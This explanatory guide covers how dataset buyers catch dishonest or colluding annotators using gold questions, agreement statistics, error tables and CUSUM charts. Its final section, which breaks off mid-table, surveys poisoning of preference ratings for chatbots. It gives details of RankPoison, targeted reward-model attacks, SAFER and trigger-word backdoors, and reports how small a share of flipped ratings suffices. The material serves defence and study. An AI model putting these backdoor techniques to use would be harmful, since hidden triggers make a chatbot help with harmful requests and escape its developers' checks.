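Classes that people often confuse need more gold questions. Suppose honest annotators label 10% of dogs "cat", and an attacker deliberately mislabels another 20%, so that 28% of the attacker's dog labels are wrong after allowing for overlap. With 30 dog questions, the threshold is 13 misses, which catches the attacker only 5% of the time. With 100 questions, the chance of catching the attacker rises to about 70%. Clearer instructions may cost less than adding questions, because reducing honest mistakes lowers the threshold.

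A buyer can also use a lower threshold if annotators who reach it only get a closer look. With a threshold of three "deer" answers in 30, the attacker who mislabels 20% of trucks gets flagged 96% of the time. The 9,000 tests would produce about 30 false alarms if honest annotators made each kind of mistake 1% of the time. For each alarm, someone can look through the photographs that the annotator gave the suspicious label.

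The test assumes that all the questions about a class are equally hard. If most annotators mislabel the same photograph, the buyer should remove it before judging anyone. The buyer should also test recent answers separately, because a long run of correct answers can hide a recent change. An annotator who answers 60 truck questions correctly and then mislabels 20% of the next 30 has an overall error rate of only 7%.

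Gold questions offer little protection against the smallest attack by Xu and colleagues. An attacker who labels a tenth of the collection would need to mislabel only 1% of the photographs they receive from outside the target class. On a test with 30 gold questions from each of the nine other classes, the attacker would wrongly choose the target class about three times. An honest annotator with a 5% error rate, spread evenly across the classes, would do so once or twice.

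### Combining gold questions with redundancy

Gold questions work better when several people label each photograph, because a coalition then has to give more false answers. With three answers per photograph, a coalition that supplies 20% of all answers can decide the labels of about 520 trucks. It therefore has to mislabel about 96% of the trucks its members see to place 500 wrong labels, and even five gold questions about trucks per account would probably reveal this.

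Larger coalitions can be more selective. If the members agree in advance which trucks to mislabel, a coalition with 30% of the answers has to mislabel 46% of trucks, and one with 40% has to mislabel 28%. With 30 truck questions and a threshold of six, a member of the 40% coalition would be flagged 88% of the time.

An attacker who splits the work among many accounts may answer only a few truck questions on each, say five, which is too few for a useful test. The buyer can instead test linked accounts as a group. Ten such accounts provide 50 answers, which is enough.

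### Reusing questions or writing new ones

Gold questions take time to prepare, so buyers want to reuse each one many times. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that when a small set repeats, workers can flag the questions they recognise. Checco, Bates and Demartini showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that such a set loses its value when many workers pool what they have seen.

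Appen shows each gold question to an annotator only once, so the size of the set limits how much one person can label. With 100 gold questions, a ten-question quiz and one gold question on each ten-item page, an annotator runs out after 90 pages, or 810 ordinary photographs. The running example has 150,000 answers, so it would need at least 186 annotators. If the buyer wants 100 people to label 1,500 photographs each, the set needs 177 gold questions, which all the annotators can share.

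This limit also makes an attack harder. In a job with one answer per photograph, an attacker has to label at least a tenth of the collection to mislabel 500 trucks. At 810 photographs per account, that would take seven accounts. Appen has a setting that lets people continue after they run out of gold questions, but it removes the limit and leaves the rest of their work untested. A buyer with more gold questions can still limit each annotator's work in Label Studio, which has a separate cap on items per annotator.

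CVAT offers two ways to balance the buyer's labeling effort against the reuse of test images. In "honeypots" mode, it mixes images from a small set into many batches of work, so the buyer labels fewer images but annotators see them repeatedly. In "ground truth" mode, the buyer labels a random part of the collection separately and compares those labels with the annotators' ordinary answers. This adds no test questions to the annotators' work, so they have none to recognise.

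Ground truth mode works best for people who do a large share of the job. If the buyer labels 5% of the 50,000 photographs, about 250 of those will show trucks. In a single-answer job, an attacker who supplies half the labels will have labeled about 125 of those truck photographs, while an annotator who supplies 1% will have labeled two or three. A buyer could use this mode for the main contributors and add ordinary gold questions for everyone else.

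Replacing questions regularly also limits what annotators can share. Scale AI recommends at least 30 evaluation tasks before a project starts and new ones every week. Thirty questions spread evenly over ten classes include only three about trucks, but the buyer can add up each annotator's results across weeks. After ten weekly sets of that size, an annotator who answers every set will have answered 30 truck questions. HumanSignal's *Scaling AI Data Quality* recommends giving each annotator a different selection from a large set.

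If only 1% of a collection belongs to some class, a random set of 100 gold questions will contain about one example of it. Appen suggests a mix of classes between the collection's actual proportions and an equal number of questions for each answer. A buyer worried about one rare class may need more examples of it than that mix provides.

### Turning finished items into gold questions

The cheapest way to get new gold questions is to reuse items that annotators have already labeled. Appen lets buyers do this once a job has at least 100 finished rows. Potato can do it automatically when, for example, three annotators have answered an item and all agree.

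Automatically converting labeled items into gold questions makes the questions easier, because items that people disagree about never qualify. With a 5% error rate, that excludes about 14% of the collection. Appen's *How to* guide on high-confidence rows warns that a set made only from these rows may lack variety in difficulty and answers, and recommends adding them to a set that already has that variety.

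A coalition could also get a wrong answer accepted as gold. With three answers per photograph, one that supplies 20% of the answers will provide all three on 0.8% of trucks, or about 40. If its members label them all "deer", automatic conversion will make gold questions out of as many as 40 wrong labels, and honest annotators who answer "truck" will lose points.

Potato has two safeguards. It does not grade annotators on gold questions created from their own answers, and it ignores automated labeling tools when measuring agreement, because they often make the same mistakes. Neither safeguard would stop human annotators who collude, so someone who works for the buyer should check each item before it becomes a gold question, which takes only a few seconds for a photograph of a truck.

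### Separating authors, annotators and reviewers

The people who write gold questions should not also label the dataset or manage those who do. In Khan's system, doctors, administrators and the most senior annotator provide the answers, and other annotators then label the same calls without knowing which ones are being used to test them. Whoever writes the questions still knows everything a colluding annotator would need, so the buyer can also keep some questions from the vendor altogether.

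Changes to the answers also need a record. Khan's system saves a copy of the correct answer when a call enters someone's batch, and grades against that copy. Appen instead recalculates scores after a correction, so people who failed because of a bad question can return. This is fairer to honest annotators, but a dishonest question writer could change an answer to get a failed colleague reinstated. A buyer can allow corrections but keep the original answers and record who changed each one and why.

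Reviewers need gold questions of their own. In Label Studio, managers are exempt from the evaluation, and a reviewer who also labels items can fail it and still review other people's work. Scale AI has separate evaluation tasks that test whether someone can correct another person's labels. The reviewer in the earlier example, who settled disputes about 710 trucks, had to mislabel 70% of them. If the buyer added five disputes about trucks with known answers, that reviewer would get all five right only 0.2% of the time.

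Label Studio can also grade annotators without gold questions, by the share of their reviewed work that reviewers accept. Work that a reviewer corrects and then accepts counts as accepted, so an annotator could mislabel trucks and still get a perfect score if reviewers fixed every mistake. The score also depends on the reviewers' honesty.

### When the answer key is wrong

Honest people can lose work because of gold questions. Under Appen's older rules, anyone who failed the quiz got no pay for it and could never join that job. If an annotator passes but later falls below the pass mark, Appen disregards all their answers, including the correct ones.

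A few wrong answers in the key can cause a good annotator to fail. If five of 50 gold questions have the wrong answer, an annotator who labels 95% of photographs correctly will score about 86% and will usually miss a 90% pass mark. Such errors are likely if the buyer turns finished items into gold questions without checking their labels. In CIFAR-10N, the majority vote was wrong on almost 9% of photographs.

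Short quizzes also reject some capable people by chance. On ten equally difficult questions, someone with 82% accuracy, the average for CIFAR-10N annotators, would fail about 9% of the time if the pass mark were 70% and about 56% of the time if it were 90%.

Removing honest annotators also helps a coalition. Suppose ten of 100 equally busy annotators collude, and 30 of the honest ones fail bad gold questions and are removed. The coalition's share of answers rises from 10% to 14%. With three answers per photograph, the number of truck photographs whose labels it can decide rises from 140 to about 277.

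Questions of opinion need extra care, because an honest person may disagree with the key. Fleisig and colleagues found that filters scoring annotators by their answer patterns, instead of by gold questions, often removed honest people with minority views. These filters worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of annotators.

Buyers can find most bad questions by letting annotators contest them. Appen reports how many people miss and contest each question, and automatically pauses the job if the numbers are too high. The buyer can then correct the answer, accept a second one or remove the question. Khan also recommends letting annotators answer "unsure", because people without that option will make up an answer. But for gold questions about trucks, the buyer should count how often each annotator answers "unsure", since an attacker could do so to avoid being graded.

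## Reading agreement scores and individual work records

Gold questions test only a small part of an annotator's work. When several people label each photograph, the buyer can also compare every answer with the others at no extra cost. The result depends heavily on whether the buyer reduces this comparison to one number or breaks it down by annotator and class.

### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

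Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement between two annotators for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each picked labels at random, in the same proportions as in their real work. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Suppose two honest annotators agree on 90% of the photographs in the running example. With ten equally common classes, they would agree on 10% by chance, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or about 0.889.

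Suppose one of them labels 20% of trucks "deer" and otherwise works as before. Agreement on trucks falls by a fifth, from 90% to 72%, but trucks are only a tenth of the collection, so the overall figures hardly change.

| Measure | Two honest annotators | One honest, one who mislabels 20% of trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on all photographs | 90% | 88.2% |
| Kappa, all classes | 0.889 | 0.869 |
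| Agreement on trucks | 90% | 72% |
| Kappa for "truck or not" | 0.889 | 0.780 |

An honest annotator who was slightly less careful on every class could also have a kappa of 0.869, so nobody would investigate that number. The 72% would stand out in a table with one row per class.

Krippendorff's alpha also works when some items have more answers than others. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. If two answers to the same photograph differ 10% of the time, and two answers picked at random from the whole job differ 90% of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.10 / 0.90, which is again 0.889.

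Alpha changes little even when an attack succeeds. In the previous section's example, each photograph gets three answers and the coalition supplies 40% of all answers. If its members agree to call about 1,420 particular trucks "deer", they win the vote on 500 of them. Alpha for the whole job falls from 0.889 to about 0.876, still well above the 0.8 that Appen describes as near-perfect.

Counting disagreements by class pair is far more sensitive. If honest annotators confuse trucks and deer 1% of the time in each direction, about 300 photographs will have answers split between "truck" and "deer". The coalition raises that number to about 1,300. On roughly 560 of them, the vote is two to one for "deer". Nearly three-quarters of those 560 show trucks, so a buyer who opened 20 of them would see about 15 trucks.

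### A real case on Mechanical Turk

For *Brexit Means Brexit*, researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers to label Reddit posts as supporting Brexit, opposing it, or neither. Eight workers labeled each post, and the most common answer became the post's label. The agreement score was the share of answers that matched that label, with no correction for chance.

The researchers first tried different entry requirements on batches of 200 posts. The best combination admitted workers from four English-speaking countries who had completed at least 1,000 tasks with an approval rate of at least 98%. Agreement with that combination was 0.7975. They also tried a ten-question entry test, but only 11 of 47 people scored 80% or more, too few to finish the work.

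The first two full batches, of 1,000 posts each, had agreement scores of only 0.746 and 0.710. Even these scores were inflated, because they left out posts on which fewer than five of the eight workers agreed. With every post included, agreement was 0.671 and 0.597. The workers' speed was another clue, since they finished the worse batch in 14 hours and the other in three days.

A few prolific workers had labeled posts without reading them, at random or by a fixed pattern. Their high approval rates were weak evidence of good work because many buyers avoid rejecting work for fear of bad reviews from workers. The researchers compared each worker's answers with the majority of the other seven. They removed the answers of anyone who matched less than 25% of the time and had those posts labeled again. The scores rose to 0.866 and 0.908, but the second covers only about a third of its batch because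 the other posts lacked five matching answers.

For later batches, the researchers admitted only an allowlist of workers who had given at least 20 answers and matched the majority at least half the time. Agreement on those batches was 0.740 with every post included and 0.804 without the disputed posts.

The kind of worker these limits catch depends on how common each label is. In the final dataset, 78% of posts were labeled "neither", 18% against Brexit and 4.5% for it.

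| Worker | Matches the majority | Under 25%? | Could join the allowlist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "for Brexit" | About 5% | Yes | No |
| Picks one of the three answers at random | About 33% | Usually not | 9% chance after 20 answers |
| Always answers "neither" | About 78% | No | Yes |
| Honest, except for calling every anti-Brexit post "neither" | About 67% | No | Yes |

The limits remove people whose answers are plainly unrelated to the posts, but they miss a spammer who always gives the most common answer, "neither", and an attacker with a planned target. The spammer would get a kappa of 0, because chance alone explains all of that person's agreement. Kappa would still miss the attacker, who reads the posts and labels most of them correctly.

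### An error table for each annotator

The confusion matrix that the Dawid-Skene model estimates for each annotator is also useful by itself. A buyer can build a simpler version by counting. Wherever the other two annotators of a photograph agree, the buyer treats their answer as the true class and records the label given by the annotator being checked. The buyer has to leave that annotator's own vote out when choosing the true class, or it would count as evidence in their favor.

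In a job with 100 equally busy annotators and three answers per photograph, each person sees about 150 trucks. These are typical truck rows from three people's tables:

| Annotator | "Truck" | "Car" | "Deer" | Seven other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with 5% errors | 142 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| The same, but mislabels 20% of trucks | 114 | 3 | 31 | 2 |
| Spammer who answers at random | 15 | 15 | 15 | 105 |

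The spammer's row is the same for every true class, while the attacker's table looks normal except for one cell.

The binomial test for gold questions also works here, and it has more evidence to use because the other two annotators will agree on about 135 of the 150 trucks. If honest people call a truck "deer" 1% of the time and the buyer allows for 9,000 tests, as before, the threshold is ten "deer" answers. An attacker who mislabels 20% of trucks will almost always reach it, and one who mislabels 10% will reach it about 88% of the time. With sixty gold questions about trucks, the test would catch the 10% attacker only 39% of the time.

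However, this comparison depends on the other two annotators being honest. With the 40% coalition, an honest annotator is outvoted by two coalition members on 16% of the chosen trucks (0.4²), and the honest answer is counted as an error. A coalition member is outvoted by two honest annotators on 36% of them (0.6²), so coalition members still have the higher error rate on these trucks. The two rates are equal when the coalition makes up 50% of annotators, and above that honest annotators have the higher rate.

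### Finding annotators who work together

Two annotators who always agree may both be good, so frequent agreement is weak evidence that they are colluding. Shared mistakes are much stronger evidence. If honest annotators independently label 1% of trucks "deer", a given pair will both make that mistake on about one truck in 10,000.

Song, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks*, turned this idea into a statistical model. Each worker has an error table for independent work, and each pair of workers has a probability *H* of colluding on any given item. Workers who collude on an item always give the same answer, so the share of items on which a pair agrees should be

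H + (1 − H) × A

where *A* is the agreement that their separate error tables predict. If the tables predict 90% and the pair agrees on 94%, *H* is 0.4. The method also subtracts a penalty for every pair with an *H* above zero, so that it doesn't treat small coincidences as collusion.

In simulations with yes-or-no questions, five of ten workers colluded by giving the same random answer to every item. Majority vote was then right about half the time, while the new method exceeded 80% accuracy when it had many items. The method failed when all five gave the wrong answer to every item, because the data were equally consistent with the other five being the liars. Song and colleagues note that a few gold questions would show which group was lying. When the same five colluded on only half of the items, the method could identify them.

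The results on real data were less encouraging. For 39 workers who identified birds in photographs, the method reported 446 colluding pairs, 305 or none, depending on how detailed its model of honest errors was. Results also depended on how many items both workers in a pair had labeled. In a dataset where pairs shared about 143 items, the simplest version of the method raised accuracy from 68% to about 74%. In another, where pairs shared about 16, the most detailed version lowered accuracy from 72% to 65%.

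The running example is closer to the second collection, since any two of the 100 annotators will label only about 30 of the same photographs, three of them trucks. The coalition colludes on less than 3% of all photographs, which raises agreement between its members by only about 0.3 percentage points. A buyer would learn more by testing accounts in groups, such as those with the same payment destination, and counting only the photographs where two members gave the same unusual answer and outvoted another annotator.

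Another option is to give all 100 annotators the same 100 photographs. About three of the ten trucks among them would be on the coalition's list, and 40 people would call each of those three "deer". This requires 10,000 extra answers, and it fails if the coalition's members compare their photographs and realise that they all received the same ones.

Jagabathula and colleagues score workers on yes-or-no questions by their part in disagreements. For each disputed item, their simpler method splits one penalty point equally among everyone who said yes and another among everyone who said no. If one person disagrees with four others, that person gets a full point and the four get a quarter each. A worker's score is their average penalty over all disputed items.

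A large enough coalition can make this method remove honest annotators. Suppose three honest annotators and five coalition members label each of 500 trucks. Each honest annotator gets a third of a penalty point per truck and each attacker gets a fifth, so removing the annotators with the highest penalties removes the honest ones.

The researchers' second method gives each side's whole point to one person, spreading the points as evenly as possible, and adds up each person's points instead of averaging them. If the honest answers came from a pool of 100 people, each honest person would get about five points. The same five attackers took part in every dispute, so each would get 100. An attacker could lower that number by spreading the work over more accounts.

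Removing up to ten workers by these scores improved the accuracy of six aggregation rules by 9.8% on average across five real collections. The workers were ordinary crowdworkers, so the result is stronger evidence that the scores help with poor work than that they help with a planned attack. Jagabathula and colleagues also proved that attackers who know the honest answers can sometimes make themselves indistinguishable from an equal number of honest workers. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* gives a way to estimate workers' error rates even when almost half of them collude, but it assumes that the others make mistakes independently and that each does so at the same rate on every item.

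### Noticing when a trusted annotator changes

Because a persistent annotator's honest early work can hide later errors in the total, the buyer needs to see each person's results in order.

Honest annotators' accuracy can also change, though large changes seem uncommon in short sessions. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) examined 2,571 crowdworkers who each labeled 200 CIFAR-10 photographs. Only 18 were more than ten percentage points less accurate in the second half of the session than in the first, and nine of those 18 had passed the attention checks. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 photographs and then got much worse, while another dropped to about 15% accuracy for a short stretch and then recovered. Harder images were not the cause, because other workers labeled the same photographs accurately.

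A change-point test looks for the moment when someone's error rate rises. The best-known one is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running score that rises when results are worse than expected, falls when they are better, and never goes below zero. An alarm sounds when the score passes a threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives the basic formula:

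new score = max(0, old score + result − expected result − allowance)

The allowance is often half a standard deviation, and a common threshold is four. These settings suit measurements that vary smoothly, but not rare errors. If the expected error rate is 1%, a single mistake would set off the alarm.

For rare errors, a buyer can use a version based on likelihoods, which *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate* (2012) also describes. Each answer changes the score by the natural logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability that an attacker gives that answer divided by the probability that an honest annotator does. Suppose an honest annotator labels 1% of trucks "deer" and an attacker labels 20% of them "deer". Each "deer" then adds ln(0.20 / 0.01), or 3.0, and each "truck" subtracts ln(0.99 / 0.80), or 0.2. In the following example, the annotator labels 100 trucks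 honestly before the attack begins, and the threshold is 14.

| Trucks | Answer | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | "Truck" | 0 |
| 101 | "Deer" | 3.0 |
| 102–105 | "Truck" | 2.2 |
| 106 | "Deer" | 5.2 |
| 107–109 | "Truck" | 4.6 |
| 110 | "Deer" | 7.6 |
| 111–115 | "Truck" | 6.6 |
| 116 | "Deer" | 9.6 |
| 117–120 | "Truck" | 8.8 |
| 121 | "Deer" | 11.8 |
| 122–126 | "Truck" | 10.8 |
| 127 | "Deer" | 13.8 |
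| 128–130 | "Truck" | 13.2 |
| 131 | "Deer" | 16.2 (alarm) |

The alarm comes after seven false answers. Over all 131 trucks, the annotator's error rate is 5%, the same as the careless annotator's, so a test on the total would be less likely to flag them. The 100 honest answers did not offset the false ones, because the score cannot fall below zero.

An attacker who mislabels 20% of trucks would set off this alarm after about 35 trucks on average. With a threshold of 14, honest answers cause on average no more than about one false alarm per 1.2 million answers (e¹⁴). Keeping a separate chart for each combination of the 100 annotators and 90 class pairs would mean processing a total of about 1.35 million answers, so the buyer should expect about one false alarm. A lower threshold would catch attackers sooner but cause more false alarms.

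These delays assume that the buyer can check nearly every truck against the answers of two honest colleagues. If the buyer can check only gold questions, and they make up one photograph in ten, the attacker will mislabel more than 60 ordinary trucks before the alarm. An attacker can also mislabel trucks at a lower rate. Below about 7%, this chart's score tends to fall, so the buyer would need a second chart designed for smaller changes.

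After an alarm, the buyer has to decide which answers to discard. The 2012 paper keeps the chart running but caps the score, so that it drops below the threshold soon after the errors stop. This helps the buyer find the end of a bad stretch if an attacker works in bursts. Checking which classes the errors fall in helps distinguish attackers from tired annotators, since tiredness usually affects several classes and an attack may affect only one.

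### Limiting what a good record can buy

A worker can build a good reputation very quickly. In the Brexit study, each task consisted of five posts, took about 45 seconds and paid 10 cents. A worker could have earned a place on the allowlist with 20 answers, or about three minutes of work, and then worked on the later batches.

A good record also gives an annotator's votes more weight. A standard rule for ten classes assigns an annotator with accuracy *p* the weight ln(9p / (1 − p)). Someone with a measured accuracy of 99.5% gets 7.5 and outvotes two people with 80%, who get 3.6 each, or 7.2 together. If the buyer caps the accuracy used in this rule at 95%, the highest possible weight is 5.1, and the two people outvote the one with the better record.

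Buyers can limit the other benefits of a good record in the same way. They can cap the share of each class that one person labels, test trusted annotators as often as new ones, and make people requalify for an allowlist with recent work. The second method of Jagabathula and colleagues has a similar effect, because honest answers don't cancel earlier penalty points. That method is harder on honest people who label a lot, since they have more chances to be in a dispute.

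### The cost to honest dissent

Checks based on agreement treat the majority label as correct. This is usually safe when the task is labeling trucks, but on questions of opinion, honest annotators with minority views can lose work.

Fleisig and colleagues measured this effect in their two datasets with known spammers. One holds 123 people's ratings of the safety of chatbot conversations, and the other holds 207 Mechanical Turk workers' answers to a survey about their work. They ranked everyone by several methods, including average kappa with the other annotators, and removed the lowest scorers.

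On the safety ratings, the kappa filter worked best when it removed only the bottom 2–4% of annotators. On the survey, no method did better than keeping everyone, so at every cutoff each method removed at least as many honest people as spammers. Removing more people also tended to move the average answers away from the honest group's and narrow the range of opinions.

Agreement filters worked especially poorly against spammers who gave the same answer every time. When the researchers added simulated spammers who always chose the most common answer, the kappa filter did worse than removing nobody. Such a spammer, like the worker who always answers "neither", can score better than an honest person with an unusual opinion.

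Penalties for disagreement can also change what honest people say. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation from 2020 to 2025 and found that workers with insecure incomes often give the answer they think the buyer wants, to avoid losing pay. They also cover evidence that people are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group, so a filter based on the majority could remove the annotators who recognise it best. Penalties also help a coalition of malicious annotators, because some honest annotators will copy a false majority if they learn that disagreeing loses them work.

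Buyers can reduce these problems by treating low agreement as a reason to review someone's work rather than remove them. Repeating a few items later also helps separate the lasting tendencies and passing lapses that Chew and colleagues describe. A distracted person will often correct a mistake the second time, while someone with a real minority view will probably give the same answer again, as will an attacker who remembers the plan. Repetition can therefore clear a careless annotator but cannot distinguish a dissenter from a saboteur. To tell those two apart, the buyer has to look at which items the person disputes and, on questions of opinion, ask for reasons.

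## Checking preference ratings and grading rubrics for language models

Checks on photo labels rely on each photo having a correct answer that most honest people will give. Companies that train chatbots also buy preference ratings, in which annotators judge which of two responses is better. Honest people often disagree on these judgments, so a dishonest rating is harder to recognise than a photo of a truck labeled "deer".

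### How a rating changes a chatbot

Suppose a user asks how to get a coffee stain out of a shirt. The chatbot writes two responses, one brief and one with a long list of precautions, and the annotator picks the brief one. The buyer stores the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response as one training example.

Many thousands of these examples train a reward model, a separate model that gives any response a score. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, describe the usual method, which assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring response A to response B depends on their scores:

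P(A preferred) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' recorded choices as likely as possible. A reversed rating therefore raises the score of the worse response and of others like it.

The chatbot then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot to produce responses with higher scores. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to its earlier version, since without one it tends to drift into nonsense. Most of the studies that use a reward model use proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this step. Annotators do not rate the new responses, so an error in the reward model can affect prompts that no person has checked.

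Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a simpler method with no reward model. It measures how much more likely the chatbot has become to write each response since this training began, on a logarithmic scale, and uses those increases in place of scores:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (increase for A − increase for B)))

The developer chooses β, which controls how strongly the ratings affect the chatbot. With DPO, a reversed rating changes the chatbot directly rather than through a reward model.

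### How honest disagreement hides an attack

The contractors who rated responses for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues report that researchers and crowdworkers at Anthropic agreed only about 63% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree on half of all pairs, so these rates correspond to kappas of roughly 0.46 and 0.26, far below the 0.889 for the two honest annotators who labeled photographs.

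Usually only one person rates each pair of responses, so there are no other ratings to outvote a false one. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) points out that in Anthropic's data, the same person wrote each prompt and rated the responses to it.

Gold questions are much less effective when honest people often miss them. Suppose honest annotators independently pick the less popular response 16% of the time, so any two of them agree on about 73% of pairs. An attacker who deliberately picks the less popular response on 20% of the pairs about one topic, and is otherwise honest, will pick it on about 33% of that topic's pairs. If the buyer has 30 gold pairs on the topic and checks 100 annotators on ten topics, the threshold must be about 15 misses to avoid flagging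 honest people, and the attacker reaches that only 4% of the time. The buyer would need about 200 gold pairs on that topic to catch the attacker 95% of the time. In the truck example, 60 gold questions were enough, partly because the buyer could count "deer" answers separately from other mistakes, which isn't possible with preference ratings because they have only two possible answers.

The buyer also has to know the right answer to each gold pair. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* that even manual screening cannot reliably identify false ratings, because any suspect rating might be an unusual but sincere opinion. A buyer can avoid this problem by using pairs in which one response is plainly false or dangerous, but a careful attacker will rate those honestly and reverse ratings only on close calls.

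Having several people rate each pair also gives weaker protection when honest raters disagree. Suppose three people rate each pair, and one is an attacker who votes for the less popular response. If honest raters pick that response 16% of the time, at least one of the other two will agree with the attacker on 29% of pairs (1 − 0.84²), giving the attacker a majority. On a pair that divides people evenly, the attacker's choice wins 75% of the time.

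### Attacks that only reverse ratings

An annotator who receives pairs of finished responses can only choose between them. The contractor who admitted to sabotage had this level of access, and several studies have examined how much an attacker with a plan could do with it.

Wang and colleagues designed the RankPoison attack to make a chatbot write longer answers, which cost more to produce. They used a public collection of about 330,000 response pairs rated for harmlessness. The attack selects pairs in which the annotator preferred the shorter response and an untampered reward model gave both responses similar scores. It then reverses the ratings of the selected pairs whose responses differ most in length. The two responses in each pair are close in safety, so the reversed ratings look like ordinary disagreement.

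Reversing a carefully selected 5% of all ratings raised the average answer length from 63 to 86 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The altered chatbot gave a longer answer than the untampered one to 73% of prompts. Picking the 5% at random from pairs with a shorter preferred response lowered that figure to 57%. Harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9% with the careful selection and to 13.7% with the random one.

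In another test, the trigger was any question that began with "How". The altered chatbot gave longer answers to 70% of these questions and to 54% of other prompts. The effect therefore survived into the final chatbot, but the backdoor was weak because prompts without the trigger were also affected. Fewer than a quarter of the prompts contained the trigger, so the attacker had to reverse more than a fifth of the ratings on those prompts. The reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer response fell from 71% to 60% on "How" questions and hardly changed on the rest. A buyer who tested the reward model on each type of question separately could have noticed that drop.

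Wu and colleagues had the narrower goal of making the reward model favor one target response. Their attack finds pairs whose losing response resembles the target and reverses those ratings. For a language model trained on 30,000 pairs, reversing 0.3% of the ratings, or about 90, succeeded 100% of the time, even though an untampered reward model scored the target lowest. That result comes from a single run. It also depends on the dataset, which contains many nearly identical responses, so the reversals all push in the same direction. In two of three simulated robot-control tasks, reversing 10% of the ratings succeeded only slightly more than half the time.

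The effect carried over to the final chatbot. With 1% of the ratings reversed, the chatbot chose a randomly selected target response 93% of the time, and with 5% reversed, 99% of the time. An untampered chatbot did so less than 1% of the time. The attack used no trigger, so it changes the chatbot's answer to a certain prompt for every user, and an ordinary test that included the prompt would reveal it.

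In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) studied DPO on a fixed set of ratings, using a simplified model whose preferences depend on a weighted sum of features. They proved that reversing a given rating shifts the training signal by the same amount and in the same direction, whatever the model has learned so far. The attacker therefore has to find a set of ratings to reverse whose shifts add up to the desired change.

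This also limits what an attacker can do. Suppose each reversal shifts the signal by at most one unit. A hundred reversals in completely unrelated directions shift it by at most 10 units in total (the square root of 100), but a hundred in the same direction can shift it by up to 100. A collection with many similar pairs is therefore easier to attack, which fits Wu and colleagues' explanation of their result. The buyer can reduce this risk by removing near-duplicate pairs before anyone rates them.

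The experiments by Yang and colleagues were small. In one, their method found which seven of 50 ratings to reverse to produce a target model. The researchers had built the target by reversing those seven ratings, so they knew a solution existed. The study does not estimate how many ratings it would take to plant a backdoor in a real chatbot.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, use a reward model's internal features to choose which ratings to reverse. They identify features that respond to safety, such as one for content that promotes harm, and reverse the ratings that most reinforce safe behavior. In their experiments on about 102,000 pairs, reversing a small number of ratings substantially lowered the reward model's safety score but barely changed its score for ordinary chat. They tested only reward models, so their results don't show how much the reversals would affect a chatbot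 trained with one.

### Attacks that also write the prompts

Some annotators write prompts as well as rating the responses, which lets them put a trigger in the text. Rando and Tramèr simulated such an annotator using Anthropic's data. They added a secret word to the end of some prompts and reversed the ratings, so that the more harmful response counted as the better one. They wanted a chatbot that would comply with any harmful request containing the word and behave safely otherwise.

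The table shows how often, in percent, a reward model with 7 billion parameters scored the safer of two responses higher. The collection had about 42,500 pairs, so 0.5% is about 212 pairs.

| Share of pairs changed | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 73.3 |
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 |
| 1% | 74.6 | 42.3 |
| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 |
| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 |

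A test on ordinary prompts would not reveal the attack even with 10% of the pairs changed. But the backdoor was much harder to get into the finished chatbot, which required changing 5% of the pairs. The attacker needed 3% if they wanted harmful answers only about murder, or if the buyer ran the last stage of training twice. During that stage, the chatbot writes its own responses, and the attacker can choose only the prompts it sees. The attacker would lose that influence too if the buyer used new prompts.

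Rando and Tramèr concluded that poisoning 5% of the data was probably impractical. But about 20 crowdworkers supplied some 80% of Anthropic's data, an average of 4% each, so two of them working together could have poisoned more than 5%.

Later research suggests that the minimum is below 5%. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) found that 0.5% could be enough against DPO if the attacker chose the most influential pairs. Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GREAT*, showed that a small share could also work against training with a reward model. Their trigger is an angry remark in a prompt that asks for help with violence, which, unlike a secret word, occurs in normal conversation. The attacker adds such remarks to some prompts and reverses the ratings.

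People express anger in many ways, so the researchers generated about 4,700 angry remarks for training and selected a varied, representative subset. They tested the finished chatbot on remarks it had not seen. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers from Gemma-2B, a small language model, under this attack and under one triggered by a fixed secret word.

| Training method | Share of pairs changed | Ordinary prompts | New angry remarks | Fixed secret word |
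|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1% | 21.3 | 61.7 | 67.5 |
| DPO | 10% | 23.5 | 76.0 | 68.0 |
| Reward model and PPO | 1% | 22.0 | 57.3 | 62.5 |
| Reward model and PPO | 10% | 24.3 | 69.2 | 70.1 |

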